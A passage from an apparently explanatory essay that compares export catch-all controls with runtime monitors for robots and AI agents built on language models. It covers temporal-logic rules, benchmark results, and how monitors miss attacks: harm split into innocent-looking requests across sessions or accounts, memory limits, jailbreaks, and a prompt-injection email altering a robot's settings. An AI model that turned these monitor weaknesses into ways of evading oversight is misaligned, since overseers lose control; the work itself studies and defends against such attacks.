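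Knowledge here includes even awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer it if an exporter consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. The American test therefore falls somewhere between the EU's second and third triggers, and exporters gain less by asking no questions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, can also tell a company directly that it needs a licence. Exporters call these notices "is informed" letters, after the wording of the rules. In August 2022, such a letter stopped Nvidia from selling two of its most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. In October, a published rule set similar limits for all exporters. A letter can take effect at once, while a new list entry takes time to draft. But a letter binds only the companies that receive it, and a competitor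 with a similar product may not know it exists.

The bureau's "Know Your Customer" guidance explains when an exporter has to ask questions, which Article 4 leaves open. It describes warning signs, called red flags, such as a buyer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, a product that does not fit the buyer's business, a customer who declines the usual installation or training, and a delivery address that belongs to a freight forwarder. Without a red flag, an exporter can generally rely on what the customer says. If one appears, the exporter must inquire, and if the answers do not resolve the concern, it should hold the sale or take it to the bureau. The guidance warns firms not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from volunteering information.

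SRC's approach to Walter Somers would have raised the first of those flags. The forge inquired and told the authorities, much as the American guidance recommends, but the system failed at the next stage.

A robot could also have red flags, such as a cup of cleaner on the dining table. Its designers would have to specify in advance what those red flags are and which answers are good enough for the robot to continue.

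In September 2025 the United States extended the Entity List's end-user restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, since a listed buyer might hide behind such a firm. That November, during a trade truce with China, it suspended the change until 9 November 2026. Unless the government has extended the suspension, exporters now have to check who owns a customer as well as the customer's name.

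### How much trade the rules affect

EU governments authorised dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion in 2024, about 3% of the EU's goods exports, according to the European Commission's 2026 report. They refused 487 transactions worth €0.2 billion. These figures cover all dual-use trade, most of it in listed items, so they are a poor measure of the catch-all alone.

The report has no separate count of catch-all cases. The closest figure is for "Other/non-listed items", which accounted for €3.2 billion, or 9% of the value of individual licences. An individual licence allows one exporter to supply one end user. This category combines unlisted goods with others that fit nowhere else, and the figure covers only exports that governments permitted. It doesn't show how many licences exporters sought because an authority had informed them, because of what they knew or because of what they suspected.

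Refusals are rare. Officials granted 18,549 individual licences in 2024, and if all 487 refusals concerned applications for such licences, they turned down about 2.6% of those they decided. Refusals are a smaller share of the year's 133,470 authorisations and notifications, but that total includes 89,388 under EU general authorisations, which let exporters send certain goods to approved destinations without a decision on each case.

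Governments refused the transactions because of security risks associated with the end use, according to the European Commission (2026). The goods never arrived, so nobody can check whether the buyers would have misused them. Precision is therefore impossible to calculate, as it was for reports about drug precursors. Recall cannot be calculated either, because exports that successfully hide their purpose do not appear in the statistics. National authorities reported 270 infringements of the dual-use rules in 2024, up from 192 the year before, but the rise could come from more violations or better enforcement.

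### Objections and replies

Exporters have reason to complain that catch-all rules are uncertain. A firm can look up a listed item, but Article 4 does not define "grounds for suspecting", and a mistake can be a crime. A firm in doubt can ask the authority, which has the expertise and makes the decision, but this did not spare Walter Somers an investigation. The department told the firm that it needed no licence, and customs investigated it two years later. Miller argued that prosecuting its executives would be unfair after the warnings they had given. The investigation stopped when criminal charges were withdrawn in November 1990, according to Hansard (1992).

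Asking the authority reduces an exporter's uncertainty only if the authority records the question and stands by its answer. The first trigger, a written notice from the government, gives exporters more certainty because it tells them exactly which goods need a licence. But a government can issue a notice only after it has found a reason for concern, so notices cannot replace exporters' own suspicion.

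Uneven application is harder to defend. Two firms selling the same unlisted pump to the same buyer may have different duties because one is in Denmark, which has the suspicion trigger, and the other is in Germany, which does not. A buyer can therefore look for a supplier in the country with the fewest checks. Maximum prison sentences for breaking dual-use rules also varied, from three years in Slovakia to 30 in France, according to Bromley and Brockmann (2021) in *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-Use Regulation*.

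The European Commission proposed in 2016 that one member state's catch-all decision should apply throughout the EU, and that states should be able to object to each other's decisions. The member states rejected the idea. Bromley and Brockmann explain that governments resisted harmonisation mainly because they feared side effects or wanted to keep control of licensing. The governments' concerns have some merit, because countries differ in what they make and what their intelligence services know. The compromise was to share more information. A state that imposes a catch-all requirement must normally tell the others which items and end users it concerns, and they must give the information "due consideration" but do not have to follow the first state's decision.

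The sharing system can also miss combinations of different goods. Governments can consult each other about earlier refusals of an "essentially identical transaction", which means nearly the same item for the same end user or recipient. That helps if a buyer refused tubes in one country asks for the same tubes in another. But it does not link tubes from one country to aiming equipment from another, even if both are for the same gun.

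Firms may also refuse lawful business out of uncertainty. Turning away a good customer loses a seller one sale, but supplying a weapons programme may lead to prison, so caution makes sense for the firm even when the public would be better off with the sale. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the EU's figures count refusals by governments, not companies. There is some evidence of delays. Britain widened its control on unlisted items for military, police and security forces in May 2022 and applied it to China. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2022* acknowledges that the changes contributed to a growing number of complex applications that take longer to assess.

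The second trigger helps here because it lets an exporter with a real concern pass the decision to the authority instead of cancelling the sale. General authorisations also spare low-risk trade from individual review. Both depend on officials replying before the customer gives up. An exporter can often wait weeks for an answer, but someone who has asked a robot for coffee will not, so a robot that pauses needs either a person who can answer within minutes or a safe alternative, such as using a clean cup.

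The most serious objection is that exporters often don't know what their goods are for. Sheffield Forgemasters' customer gave it a plausible explanation and the number of a genuine project. Licensing officials depended on such explanations too. A minister told Parliament on 3 December that exporters had to state the precise purpose of the goods, and that inaccurate information could lead to wrong decisions (Hansard, 1990). A dishonest buyer can therefore mislead officials by deceiving the exporter, who passes on the false purpose in good faith.

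Defenders of catch-all rules can reply that this is why Article 4 has more than one trigger. Governments have intelligence that companies lack, and the first trigger lets them use it without telling the exporter its source. Companies understand their products and can tell when a specification does not suit its stated purpose. The manufacturer had the better evidence in 1988 and the intelligence services had it in 1989, so a rule that relied on only one of them would have missed the better evidence in one of those years.

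### What the rule needs in order to work

A catch-all rule works only if the officials who apply it receive the available information. Britain had a system for sharing it between departments in 1988, but officials did not use it. The Independent's *'Muddled' communications that left officials in the dark* (1996) reports from Scott's findings that the officials who dealt with export licences at times could not read intelligence reports because they were still waiting for security clearance. A robot monitor with the power to halt the arm would be similarly limited if it had no access to the previous day's log.

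It also needs a duty to ask that begins at a clearly defined point, and a written record of the answer. EU exporters who apply for a licence must state the end user, the destination and the end use, and must keep detailed records of their exports for five years, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*. If the trade department had kept even a short note of each conversation in 1988, its staff could have compared the two firms' tubes before either shipped them.

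Finally, the authority must be able to identify the customer. SRC's name was a better clue than the steel, because the company was known for designing long-range guns. The name was a good reason to look at everything else SRC was buying, though it was not proof, since the company also had civil business. Identifying the customer is harder with robots, because a family may share one account, a visitor may give a spoken command, and a compromised planner may add steps that no person requested. A monitor that cannot tell who gave a command can still track what happens to the cup.

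## Writing rules for forbidden sequences

The closest thing the robot has to a control list is a set of rules that describe forbidden sequences. For the coffee cup, the rule could be that once a container has held cleaning fluid, the robot may not serve anything in it until somebody washes it. A program can check this rule only if "once" and "until" are defined exactly, as they are in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents built on language models, finds that temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what such agents may do.

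### The coffee-cup rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic starts from simple facts, such as "the robot is serving something in the cup", each of which is true or false at a given step. Ordinary logic combines facts with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). Linear temporal logic adds operators that refer to later steps:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X *p* | *p* is true at the next step |
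| F *p* | *p* is true now or at some later step |
| G *p* | *p* is true now and at every later step |
| *p* U *q* | *q* is true now or at some later step, and *p* is true at every step before that |

The rule needs three facts about a cup *c*. At any step, soil(*c*) is true if cleaning fluid goes into the cup, wash(*c*) if someone washes it, and serve(*c*) if the robot serves food or drink in it. The rule is then:

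G ( soil(*c*) → ( ¬serve(*c*) W wash(*c*) ) )

The formula *p* W *q*, read "*p* weak until *q*", is shorthand for (*p* U *q*) ∨ G *p*. Under this rule, whenever cleaning fluid goes into the cup, the robot must not serve anything in it until someone washes it, and if nobody ever does, the robot must never serve in it again. With the ordinary U, the rule would also require someone to wash the cup eventually, so a household that threw the cup away unwashed would violate the rule.

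### Running the rule as a state machine

A program can apply this rule as a small state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state when certain events happen. Each cup gets its own machine with two states, Clean and Soiled. Soiling moves it from Clean to Soiled, and washing moves it back. Serving is allowed in Clean but not in Soiled. All other events leave the state unchanged. For the plan with the coffee cup, the machine runs like this:

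| Command | Event for this cup | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour some cleaning fluid into the cup | Soil | Clean | Soiled |
| Wipe the sink | None | Soiled | Soiled |
| Put the cup on the table | None | Soiled | Soiled |
| Water the plants | None | Soiled | Soiled |
| Take out the rubbish | None | Soiled | Soiled |
| Serve coffee in the cup on the table | Serve | Soiled | Not allowed, so the robot refuses |

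The machine allows the coffee in the harmless versions of the plan, where the robot washes the cup first or pours the cleaner only afterwards. Unrelated chores make no difference, however many there are, so the monitor does not have to search the log for dangerous combinations. For 300 commands, the machine makes 300 updates and stores one bit per cup.

The machine assumes that the cup is clean when the monitor is switched on. If someone had already filled the cup with cleaner, the machine would still start in Clean and allow the coffee.

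### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it only observes a system's steps and halts the system before a violation. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Reading a file and sending a message are both ordinary, like pouring cleaner and serving coffee. His machine, which he calls a security automaton, has the same two states as the cup's but no equivalent of washing. He proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if:

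- the verdict on a run depends on that run alone, and not on what the system might have done instead;
- nothing that happens later can make up for a violation;
- every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. The cup rule is one, because a violation is visible as soon as the robot starts to serve, and washing the cup afterwards does not undo it. "The robot must eventually turn off the stove" is not a safety property, because the robot might always still do it later.

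Adding a deadline does not always solve this. A monitor can detect that a stove has been on for more than ten minutes, but halting the robot does not stop the clock or turn off the stove. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé et al., 2012) therefore distinguishes events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In the paper's examples, a monitor can block logins for three time units after a failure, but it cannot guarantee that a system delivers something within three time units of a request. A robot monitor could likewise keep the robot from touching a hot pan for ten minutes. To get the stove turned off in time, it would need to be able to add commands as well as block them.

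The same distinction matters when people handle the cup. A monitor cannot prevent a householder from pouring cleaner into the cup, but if it observes the pouring, it can still enforce the cup rule because it controls whether the robot serves the cup.

A state machine that reads only the trace cannot enforce the rule "The robot must not serve a harmful purpose", because it must give a poisoner and a forgetful householder the same verdict if their traces match. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) describes the same difficulty in hospitals. A doctor who sends a patient's records to a private practice that the doctor owns may want a diagnosis or a profit, and an auditor who sees only the doctor's actions can never be sure which.

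### Checking rules at three levels

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) used temporal logic to test robot planners in simulated homes. Experts sorted objects into hazard classes, such as liquids, sophisticated electronics and dangerous appliances, then wrote templates such as "never put a liquid next to sophisticated electronics". Software filled in each template with the objects in each scene, so one template could cover every glass of water and every laptop.

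The researchers tested the planners at three levels. At the level of meaning, a language model translated safety rules from English into temporal logic, and a program checked whether its formulas were logically equivalent to the experts' versions. At the plan level, the program checked the model's list of intermediate goals against the rules. At the trajectory level, the simulator carried out several attempts at each task, and the program merged them into a tree and checked that no branch broke a rule. The results for five models were:

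| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans that reached the goal safely | Simulated runs that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |

The fall from plans to simulated runs is partly due to a change of simulator and tasks, but some hazards appear only when the robot moves. A plan to pick up a lit candle and put it on a shelf breaks no rule, yet the robot may carry the candle past a towel on the way. In 100 runs of such candle tasks, GPT-5 never completed the task safely.

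The study compared planners with and without the rules in their prompts, though it had no separate set of harmless tasks. At the plan level, the rules raised the share of plans that were both safe and successful for all four larger models compared. In simulated runs, the rules raised this share for GPT-5, from 22.9 to 30.8%, but lowered it for the other three. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 19.6 to 11.1% while its share of safe runs hardly changed, so telling a planner the rules can make it less useful without making it much safer.

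Zhan and colleagues gave the planner, Claude Opus 4.7, up to three rounds of feedback, either from the rule checker, which showed exactly where it broke a rule, or from a language model acting as judge. The checker's feedback raised the share of safe and successful runs by 14.6%, compared with 8.5% for the judge's. The judge had missed or misidentified the danger in nearly 83% of unsafe runs. But the comparison probably favours the checker, because the definition of an unsafe run seems to come from the rules it checks.

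SENTINEL checks sample runs before a robot goes into use, so it can miss violations absent from those samples. Because it checks finished runs, it can include rules such as "eventually turn off the stove" that a live monitor cannot enforce just by halting the robot.

### Writing rules while the robot works

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a monitor in which a vision-language model writes the rules as the robot works. Before each action, the model looks at the scene, retrieves similar past cases from memory and writes a short test in code, such as one that checks for metal in the microwave. If the test finds a danger, the monitor blocks the action.

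A second set of tests checks the order of actions. When a task begins, the model identifies from the instruction which steps depend on each other. Some actions must come before others, such as taking a fork out of the microwave before turning it on. Others must follow an earlier action, either immediately or within a set number of steps, as with turning off the stove. If the robot breaks one of these rules, the monitor inserts the missing action and lets the plan continue.

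The developers tested RoboSafe and four other guards on three planners in a simulated household. Averaged over the planners, the results were:

| Guard | Method | Harmful tasks carried out | Long tasks planned safely | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No check | 84% | 10% | 96% |
| ThinkSafe | A model judges each action | 8% | 6% | 24% |
| Poex | Safety rules in the planner's prompt | 75% | 9% | 39% |
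| AgentSpec | Rules written by hand | 66% | 9% | 91% |
| GuardAgent | A guard designed for software agents | 54% | 9% | 54% |
| RoboSafe | Tests that a model writes for each situation | 5% | 37% | 89% |

Much like a short control list, AgentSpec seldom disturbed harmless tasks but let most of the harmful ones through. ThinkSafe stopped nearly all the harmful tasks, but also about three quarters of the harmless ones. RoboSafe avoided both problems, although it still failed to produce a safe plan for nearly two thirds of the long tasks. *SafeMind* (2025) found that requirements about time were the hardest for robot planners to satisfy. Its check just before each action raised success on these requirements to 84%.

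These tests provide little evidence about harm spread over several innocent requests. Many of RoboSafe's harmful tasks were openly dangerous, such as pouring water on a switched-on laptop. RoboSafe's short-term memory holds only the steps taken for the current instruction. If pouring the cleaner and serving the coffee were separate instructions, the pouring would no longer be in that memory when the robot served the coffee. The model would have to detect the fluid in the camera image or happen to retrieve the earlier event from long-term memory. The simple state machine avoids this problem because a cup stays Soiled from one instruction to the next.

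### How broad to make a rule

Rules that name hazard classes instead of brands still apply when a household buys a different cleaner. Designers can base these classes on existing standards. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a safety gate that takes its hazard templates from two international safety standards and can accept, reject or defer a command.

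The EU's explosives law lists substances by name rather than by class, so that a shopkeeper can look them up. If a rule covers a class, someone has to decide what belongs in it. Vinegar, for example, is both a cleaner and a food, and a robot that classes it only as a cleaner will refuse to put it on a salad.

The rule must also not be too strict about order. If it required pouring, carrying and serving to follow each other directly, wiping the sink between two of those steps would break the pattern. The cup rule requires only that soiling comes before serving, with no washing in between. For two materials that must never be in the same container, order does not matter, and the rule can forbid the result: G ¬( holds(*c*, *a*) ∧ holds(*c*, *b*) ). The EU's warning sign about unusual "combinations" also ignores order, because a buyer can store one chemical while waiting for another.

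Some harms depend on quantity. Bringing somebody one painkiller is helpful, but bringing twenty in a day could be dangerous. A monitor can count the tablets and block any delivery that would exceed the dose on the packet. US drug-precursor rules also add up purchases within a calendar month, so several can together reach a threshold that none reaches alone, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

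Designers must decide whose amounts to add together. For exports, the *Guidance on Reporting Cumulative Threshold Transactions* keeps a separate total for each exporter, chemical and customer. The robot should count tablets by the person who takes them, because several relatives may ask on that person's behalf. American sellers with more than one location must have a system to detect buyers who split purchases between locations to stay below the threshold. Two robots in one house would need a shared count for the same reason.

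Finally, a suspicion has to end. The American total resets each month, and a warning about a wet floor can expire after an hour. The suspicion about the cup should end when someone washes it, not after a set time, because the cleaner may still be in it next week. But people often wash cups when no robot is watching, so the monitor could gradually build up a long list of clean cups it treats as soiled. The robot can solve this by washing a suspect cup before using it.

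### What rules do well and what they miss

People can read a rule, argue about it and correct it, and when the robot refuses a command, the monitor can report which rule blocked it. Rules are also quick to check. A template that covers 10 cleaners and 30 cups would produce 300 rules, and Zhan and colleagues checked 500 in about a second. RoboSafe's developers measured 0.15 seconds for checking and carrying out an action, compared with 0.13 without a guard, although this seems to leave out the time the model takes to write the tests.

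Rules that run outside the planner also work when someone has manipulated it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI agents in the physical world, reports on RoboGuard, which uses a separate, trusted language model to turn safety rules into temporal logic. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Under the worst of them, RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3%.

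A monitor can enforce a rule perfectly and still miss a harm that the rule does not cover. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports 100% conformance and no harm for software agents on several benchmarks, which is strong evidence that monitors can enforce their rules. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much their own rules left out.

Researchers turned written laboratory safety rules into monitors that track the contents of each container, then tested them on 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. With correct rules prepared by people, the monitors caught only 54 of the unsafe scenarios (77%) and raised four false alarms. The system had no type of check for the hazards in the other 16. When a language model translated the rules, the monitors caught 41 of the 70.

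The facts in a rule can be incomplete too. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one. In the cup rule, soil(*c*) must cover fluid that drips from a cloth or that the robot pours in from another cup, and serve(*c*) must cover handing the cup to a guest who then fills it. If the author forgets one of these cases, the robot is unsafe even though the formula is correct.

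The monitor also needs a source of facts. Zhan and colleagues' simulator supplies the location and condition of every object, but a real robot has to infer these from its sensors. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn that the extra software this requires is often slow, brittle and a poor match for what the rule means.

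Zhan and colleagues found that, even in simulation, a rule's success depends on what the robot can see. Their rule put out the candle whenever something flammable came into view near it. It still failed in most of the candle tasks, partly because the flammable towel was often outside the camera's view. The rule would also have prevented any task that needed the candle for light.

Standard temporal logic also treats each fact as either true or false. If the robot rinses a cup quickly, the cup may be only probably clean, so the designer has to decide in advance whether a quick rinse counts as washing.

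### Adding a test of purpose

No list of rules will be complete, so a robot also needs some kind of catch-all rule for plans that its designers did not foresee. "Do not help with anything harmful" covers every case, but it does not specify what evidence to look for or how to respond, so two monitors could apply it to the same plan and reach different results without either being clearly wrong.

The purpose named in a rule needs to be specific. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) gives the example of a company that collects email addresses for "communication", which could mean sending bills or sending advertisements. Permission for a robot to use chemicals for "household tasks" would be just as vague.

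Tschantz and colleagues make the idea more precise by saying that an action is for a purpose if someone chooses it while planning to achieve that purpose. An auditor can work out the best plans for each permitted purpose. If none of them contains the action, it was not for a permitted purpose, even if the auditor never learns its real purpose. The method also excludes redundant steps. If the sink gets just as clean without moving the cup of cleaner to the dining table, moving the cup was not part of cleaning the sink.

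Restricting actions by purpose works best where few purposes are permitted, as with medical records. In a home almost any purpose is permitted, and moving a cup could count as tidying up. Sellers of explosives precursors in the EU use a narrower test of whether the intended use fits the customer's trade, which doesn't require judging the customer's character.

A robot's purpose rule could be similarly specific. Before putting a container of something poisonous where people eat or drink, the robot would look for a reason in the user's requests and ask if it found none. In the example plan, the rule applies at the third command, because "Put the cup on the table" gives a place but no reason. The user might reply that the cleaner is for polishing the table, which is plausible but could be a lie. The robot can then put the cup down, and the cup rule will still stop it from serving coffee in that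 cup.

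## What the monitor must record and connect

The cup rule can stop the coffee only if the monitor has a record that cleaning fluid went into that particular cup. The commands do not supply one, because the first does not specify which cup to use and the last does not mention cleaning fluid. A useful entry in the trace contains much more than the command:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Command | Pour some cleaning fluid into the cup |
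| Who gave it | Household account, by voice, speaker unknown |
| What the robot did | Tipped bottle 2 over cup 7 for three seconds |
| Effect on objects | Cup 7 was empty and now holds cleaning fluid |
| Place and time | Kitchen counter, Monday, 14:05 |
| Evidence for the effect | Camera image and the bottle's loss of weight |

### What goes wrong when something is missing

If the trace doesn't include the user's words, the maker cannot tell whether the user or the planner chose to pour the cleaner, and therefore cannot tell whether the planner needs to be fixed.

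A trace that records only commands is dangerous because it doesn't show whether the robot carried them out. Suppose somebody tells the robot to wash a cup, and the robot gives up because the sink is full. The monitor sees the command in the trace and marks the cup as clean, and the robot then serves coffee in it. The monitor should update the cup's state when the robot has done something to it, not when somebody asks. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) applies a similar principle to software agents. Its monitor reads what the agents produced and ignores what users asked for, since a user can give an innocent reason for almost any request.

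The history of objects matters most in this example. If the monitor records that the robot filled a cup but not which one, it must either block every cup in the house or allow them all. Cups often look alike, so the robot has to follow each one from place to place or read a tag on it. If it loses track of cup 7 among five identical cups, all six are suspect. The history must also include where the fluid goes, because if the robot empties cup 7 into a jug, the jug becomes unsafe too.

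The monitor must record where objects are to distinguish a cup of cleaner beside the sink from the same cup on the dining table. Without locations, it can't apply the purpose rule for poisonous things near food. It also needs times to put events in order, which is harder when two robots keep separate logs. Suppose one robot washes the cup at 14:00 and another pours cleaner into it at 14:05, but the second robot's clock is ten minutes slow. The combined log shows the cleaner being poured at 13:55 and the cup being washed at 14:00, so the cup appears clean.

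Recording who gave each command helps people find out afterwards whether one person gave all three. A shared account may not identify the speaker, so an entry that reads "speaker unknown" is better than one that attributes a guest's request to the account holder.

Finally, people and other machines also handle the cup. If the robot doesn't see someone wash the cup by hand, it will only wash it again, but if it doesn't see a householder pour cleaner into the cup, someone may drink the cleaner. The state machine could therefore have a third state, Unknown, for cups that have been out of the robot's view, which the robot would inspect or wash before using. If the robot always did this, it would have to check or wash nearly every cup before every coffee, so the designer has to decide when a cup that has been out of view should be marked Unknown. The robot might be allowed to use a cup from a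 closed cupboard without checking it, but not one from a workbench.

### How long to remember

A memory that covers one plan reveals little about the household, but it loses the record of the pouring as soon as the user gives a separate instruction. A day's memory covers the whole afternoon in the example, but also shows when people got up, what they ate and who visited. A memory of several months can connect Monday's cleaner with a coffee three weeks later. At 300 commands a day, though, a year's memory would hold about 110,000 entries, enough to reveal illnesses, absences and quarrels.

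Which commands the monitor keeps matters as much as how long it keeps them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) compares two kinds of memory for language models that receive many separate requests from one user. One keeps only the latest requests, so it loses early steps once enough harmless requests follow them. The paper's alternative scores every request for harmfulness and, from histories of 10 to 400 requests, keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones, however old they are.

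The researchers measured how well each method ranked harmful cases above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A large language model scored 0.71 when it judged each request alone and 0.86 when it used the selective memory. A smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends heavily on how well the judge can reason about what the memory contains.

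This kind of memory might still drop the pouring of the cleaner, the step that matters in the cup example, because it ranks requests by how harmful each looks alone. Pouring a little cleaner looks about as harmless as any other kitchen task.

Isak and Dressman's monitor tracks attack components instead of ranking requests. Experts first break each kind of attack into components, such as a web form that captures passwords. After each session, a language model marks the components that the session produced, and the monitor adds them to a record for the user's account. It flags the account when the record covers a set share of one attack's components. Harmless sessions add nothing to the record, so they do not push anything out of memory.

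In a test on 336 scenarios, this checklist caught 75.0% of the attacks, while a monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. Precision was similar, at roughly 95% and 96%. But Isak and Dressman studied only two kinds of harm, and the checklist can catch only attacks that experts have broken down in advance.

The checklist resembles the state machine for the cup, except that its ticks are permanent. That suits software, because a user who has obtained a file can keep it. But a cup can become clean again, so a robot's monitor must be able to remove ticks. It should also keep a checklist for each cup rather than each user, because the cup is dangerous no matter who filled it.

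The designer of a robot monitor can set different retention periods for different information. The monitor can remember that cup 7 holds cleaner until somebody washes it. After a day, it can delete the record of who poured the cleaner, when and why. Knowing what is in the cup is enough to prevent the poisoning. The deleted details would be useful only for an investigation, and a household might reasonably prefer not to keep them.

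### How widely to connect

The monitor also needs a rule for which records to join. Each wider circle lets it catch more plans and exposes more people:

| Records joined | What the monitor can catch | What the joined record exposes |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | A plan that a single machine carries out | The work of that machine |
| One household | One robot fills the cup and another serves from it | Each person's requests, to anyone who can read the household's log |
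| One account | One person's commands at home and at work | That person's movements between the two |
| Many accounts | A plan that several accounts carry out together | The daily lives of many innocent people |

A log from one robot omits the commands given to other robots, just as a shop that sells one of three chemicals has no record of the other two purchases. Joining records by account helps only if each person uses a single account, so the monitor must connect records across accounts to catch someone who uses several.

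Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built and measured a monitor for that widest circle. It watches software agents for cyberattacks whose steps are spread across accounts, and it works in four stages:

1. A language model scores each request, together with the conversation so far, for suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then places it in the group of earlier conversations with the closest meaning, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
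3. Each group keeps a store of its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from.
4. If the request is fairly suspicious, or its group has gathered several moderately suspicious conversations from other sessions, a second check by a language model reads them together and allows or refuses the request.

The grouping makes this fast enough for live use because the system compares a new conversation with the centre of each group instead of with every earlier conversation. It also sends only a few requests to the slow second check, and about 99% of traffic has negligible extra delay.

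To test the monitor, the researchers hid 50 attack tasks in simulated traffic from coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test five times with fresh harmless conversations. They compared it with a monitor that used the same language model but judged each session separately:

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught (recall) | Harmless conversations refused (false-positive rate) |
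|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Session by session | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Session by session | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor was better in both conditions. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it could catch 85.0% of attacks by refusing 4.30% of harmless conversations, while the session-by-session monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many.

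Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table does not show this clearly, because the gap is about 11 points at the higher ratio and between 6 and 12 at the lower one. Even with a false refusal rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse about 400 conversations in a stream of 27,200 harmless and 272 harmful ones. Attacks probably make up much less than 1% of real traffic.

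The recall figures are also somewhat generous because an attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. The researchers built the attacks themselves, so the results may not apply to attacks designed differently.

The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material accumulated from other sessions. As a single conversation grew, the flagging rate rose at first and then levelled off. Joining records from more sessions may therefore help more than keeping a longer record of one session. But an early version of the monitor kept ambiguous conversations in its groups for too long, which caused many false alarms. In response, the researchers removed duplicates and passed only the most suspicious conversations to the second check.

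### What would differ for robots

Brown and colleagues group conversations by meaning, which works because the parts of a cyberattack tend to concern the same target or technique. A robot monitor should instead group events by object and place. Pouring cleaner and serving coffee have little meaning in common, but they are connected because both involve cup 7.

The method also depends on the fragments of an attack each looking slightly suspicious, so that several of them together justify the second check. If every command in the coffee-cup plan scores close to zero, the total stays close to zero too, and the second check never runs. A robot monitor would have to run that check in response to a physical event, such as a poisonous substance entering something people drink from.

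Software agents leave a more complete record than robots do, because their requests pass through the provider's servers. Much of what happens to a physical object, such as a cup, is done by people in another room, where the monitor may not record it.

Monitoring robots has a different advantage, because objects must be in the same place before they can do harm together. An attacker can assemble a cyberattack from accounts on three continents, but a cleaning product can poison coffee only if it ends up in the same cup. For most household dangers, linking the records within one home would therefore catch nearly everything that linking records across a million homes would. The exceptions are plans whose parts are transported from elsewhere, as the supergun's tubes were. Wider linking is therefore easier to justify for workshops, laboratories and delivery robots than for a robot that makes coffee.

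### What EU law requires robots to record

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 contains recording duties for the machines it covers. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe. Three of its duties concern the trace:

- The control system must allow a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software, for five years after each upload.
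- If the machine's behaviour can evolve by itself and it works with varying levels of autonomy, the control system must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems. The data must remain available for one year.
- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to the software or its configuration. The regulation sets no period for keeping this evidence.

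The last duty would help in Sun and Zhang's case, where an email led an agent to reduce a joint's permitted rotation, because the change to the settings file would leave evidence. None of the three duties requires a robot to record what is in a cup. The second comes closest, but it covers the decisions of safety systems, such as stopping when a person comes near, and no safety system makes a decision when the robot pours cleaner. If a maker adds a monitor for harmful plans and it counts as a software-based safety system, the second duty may cover the monitor's decisions.

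The logs required by the first two duties are "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine with the regulation's safety requirements, after a national authority has made a reasoned request. A maker therefore needs a separate justification to search a year of household data for suspicious plans.

The EU's AI Act has broader logging rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Both articles would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery under the original Act. The EU changed this with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026.

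Under the amended law, the European Commission must add matching requirements, including those on logs, to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP points out that their practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. AI that is high-risk because of its use, rather than because it is part of a regulated product, stays directly under the AI Act. The Act's rules for such AI apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timetable was updated in October 2026.

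The machinery duties are therefore likely to be the main recording rules for a household robot sold in 2027. Following them would not produce the history that the cup rule needs, so makers will have to decide whether to collect it.

### The privacy objection

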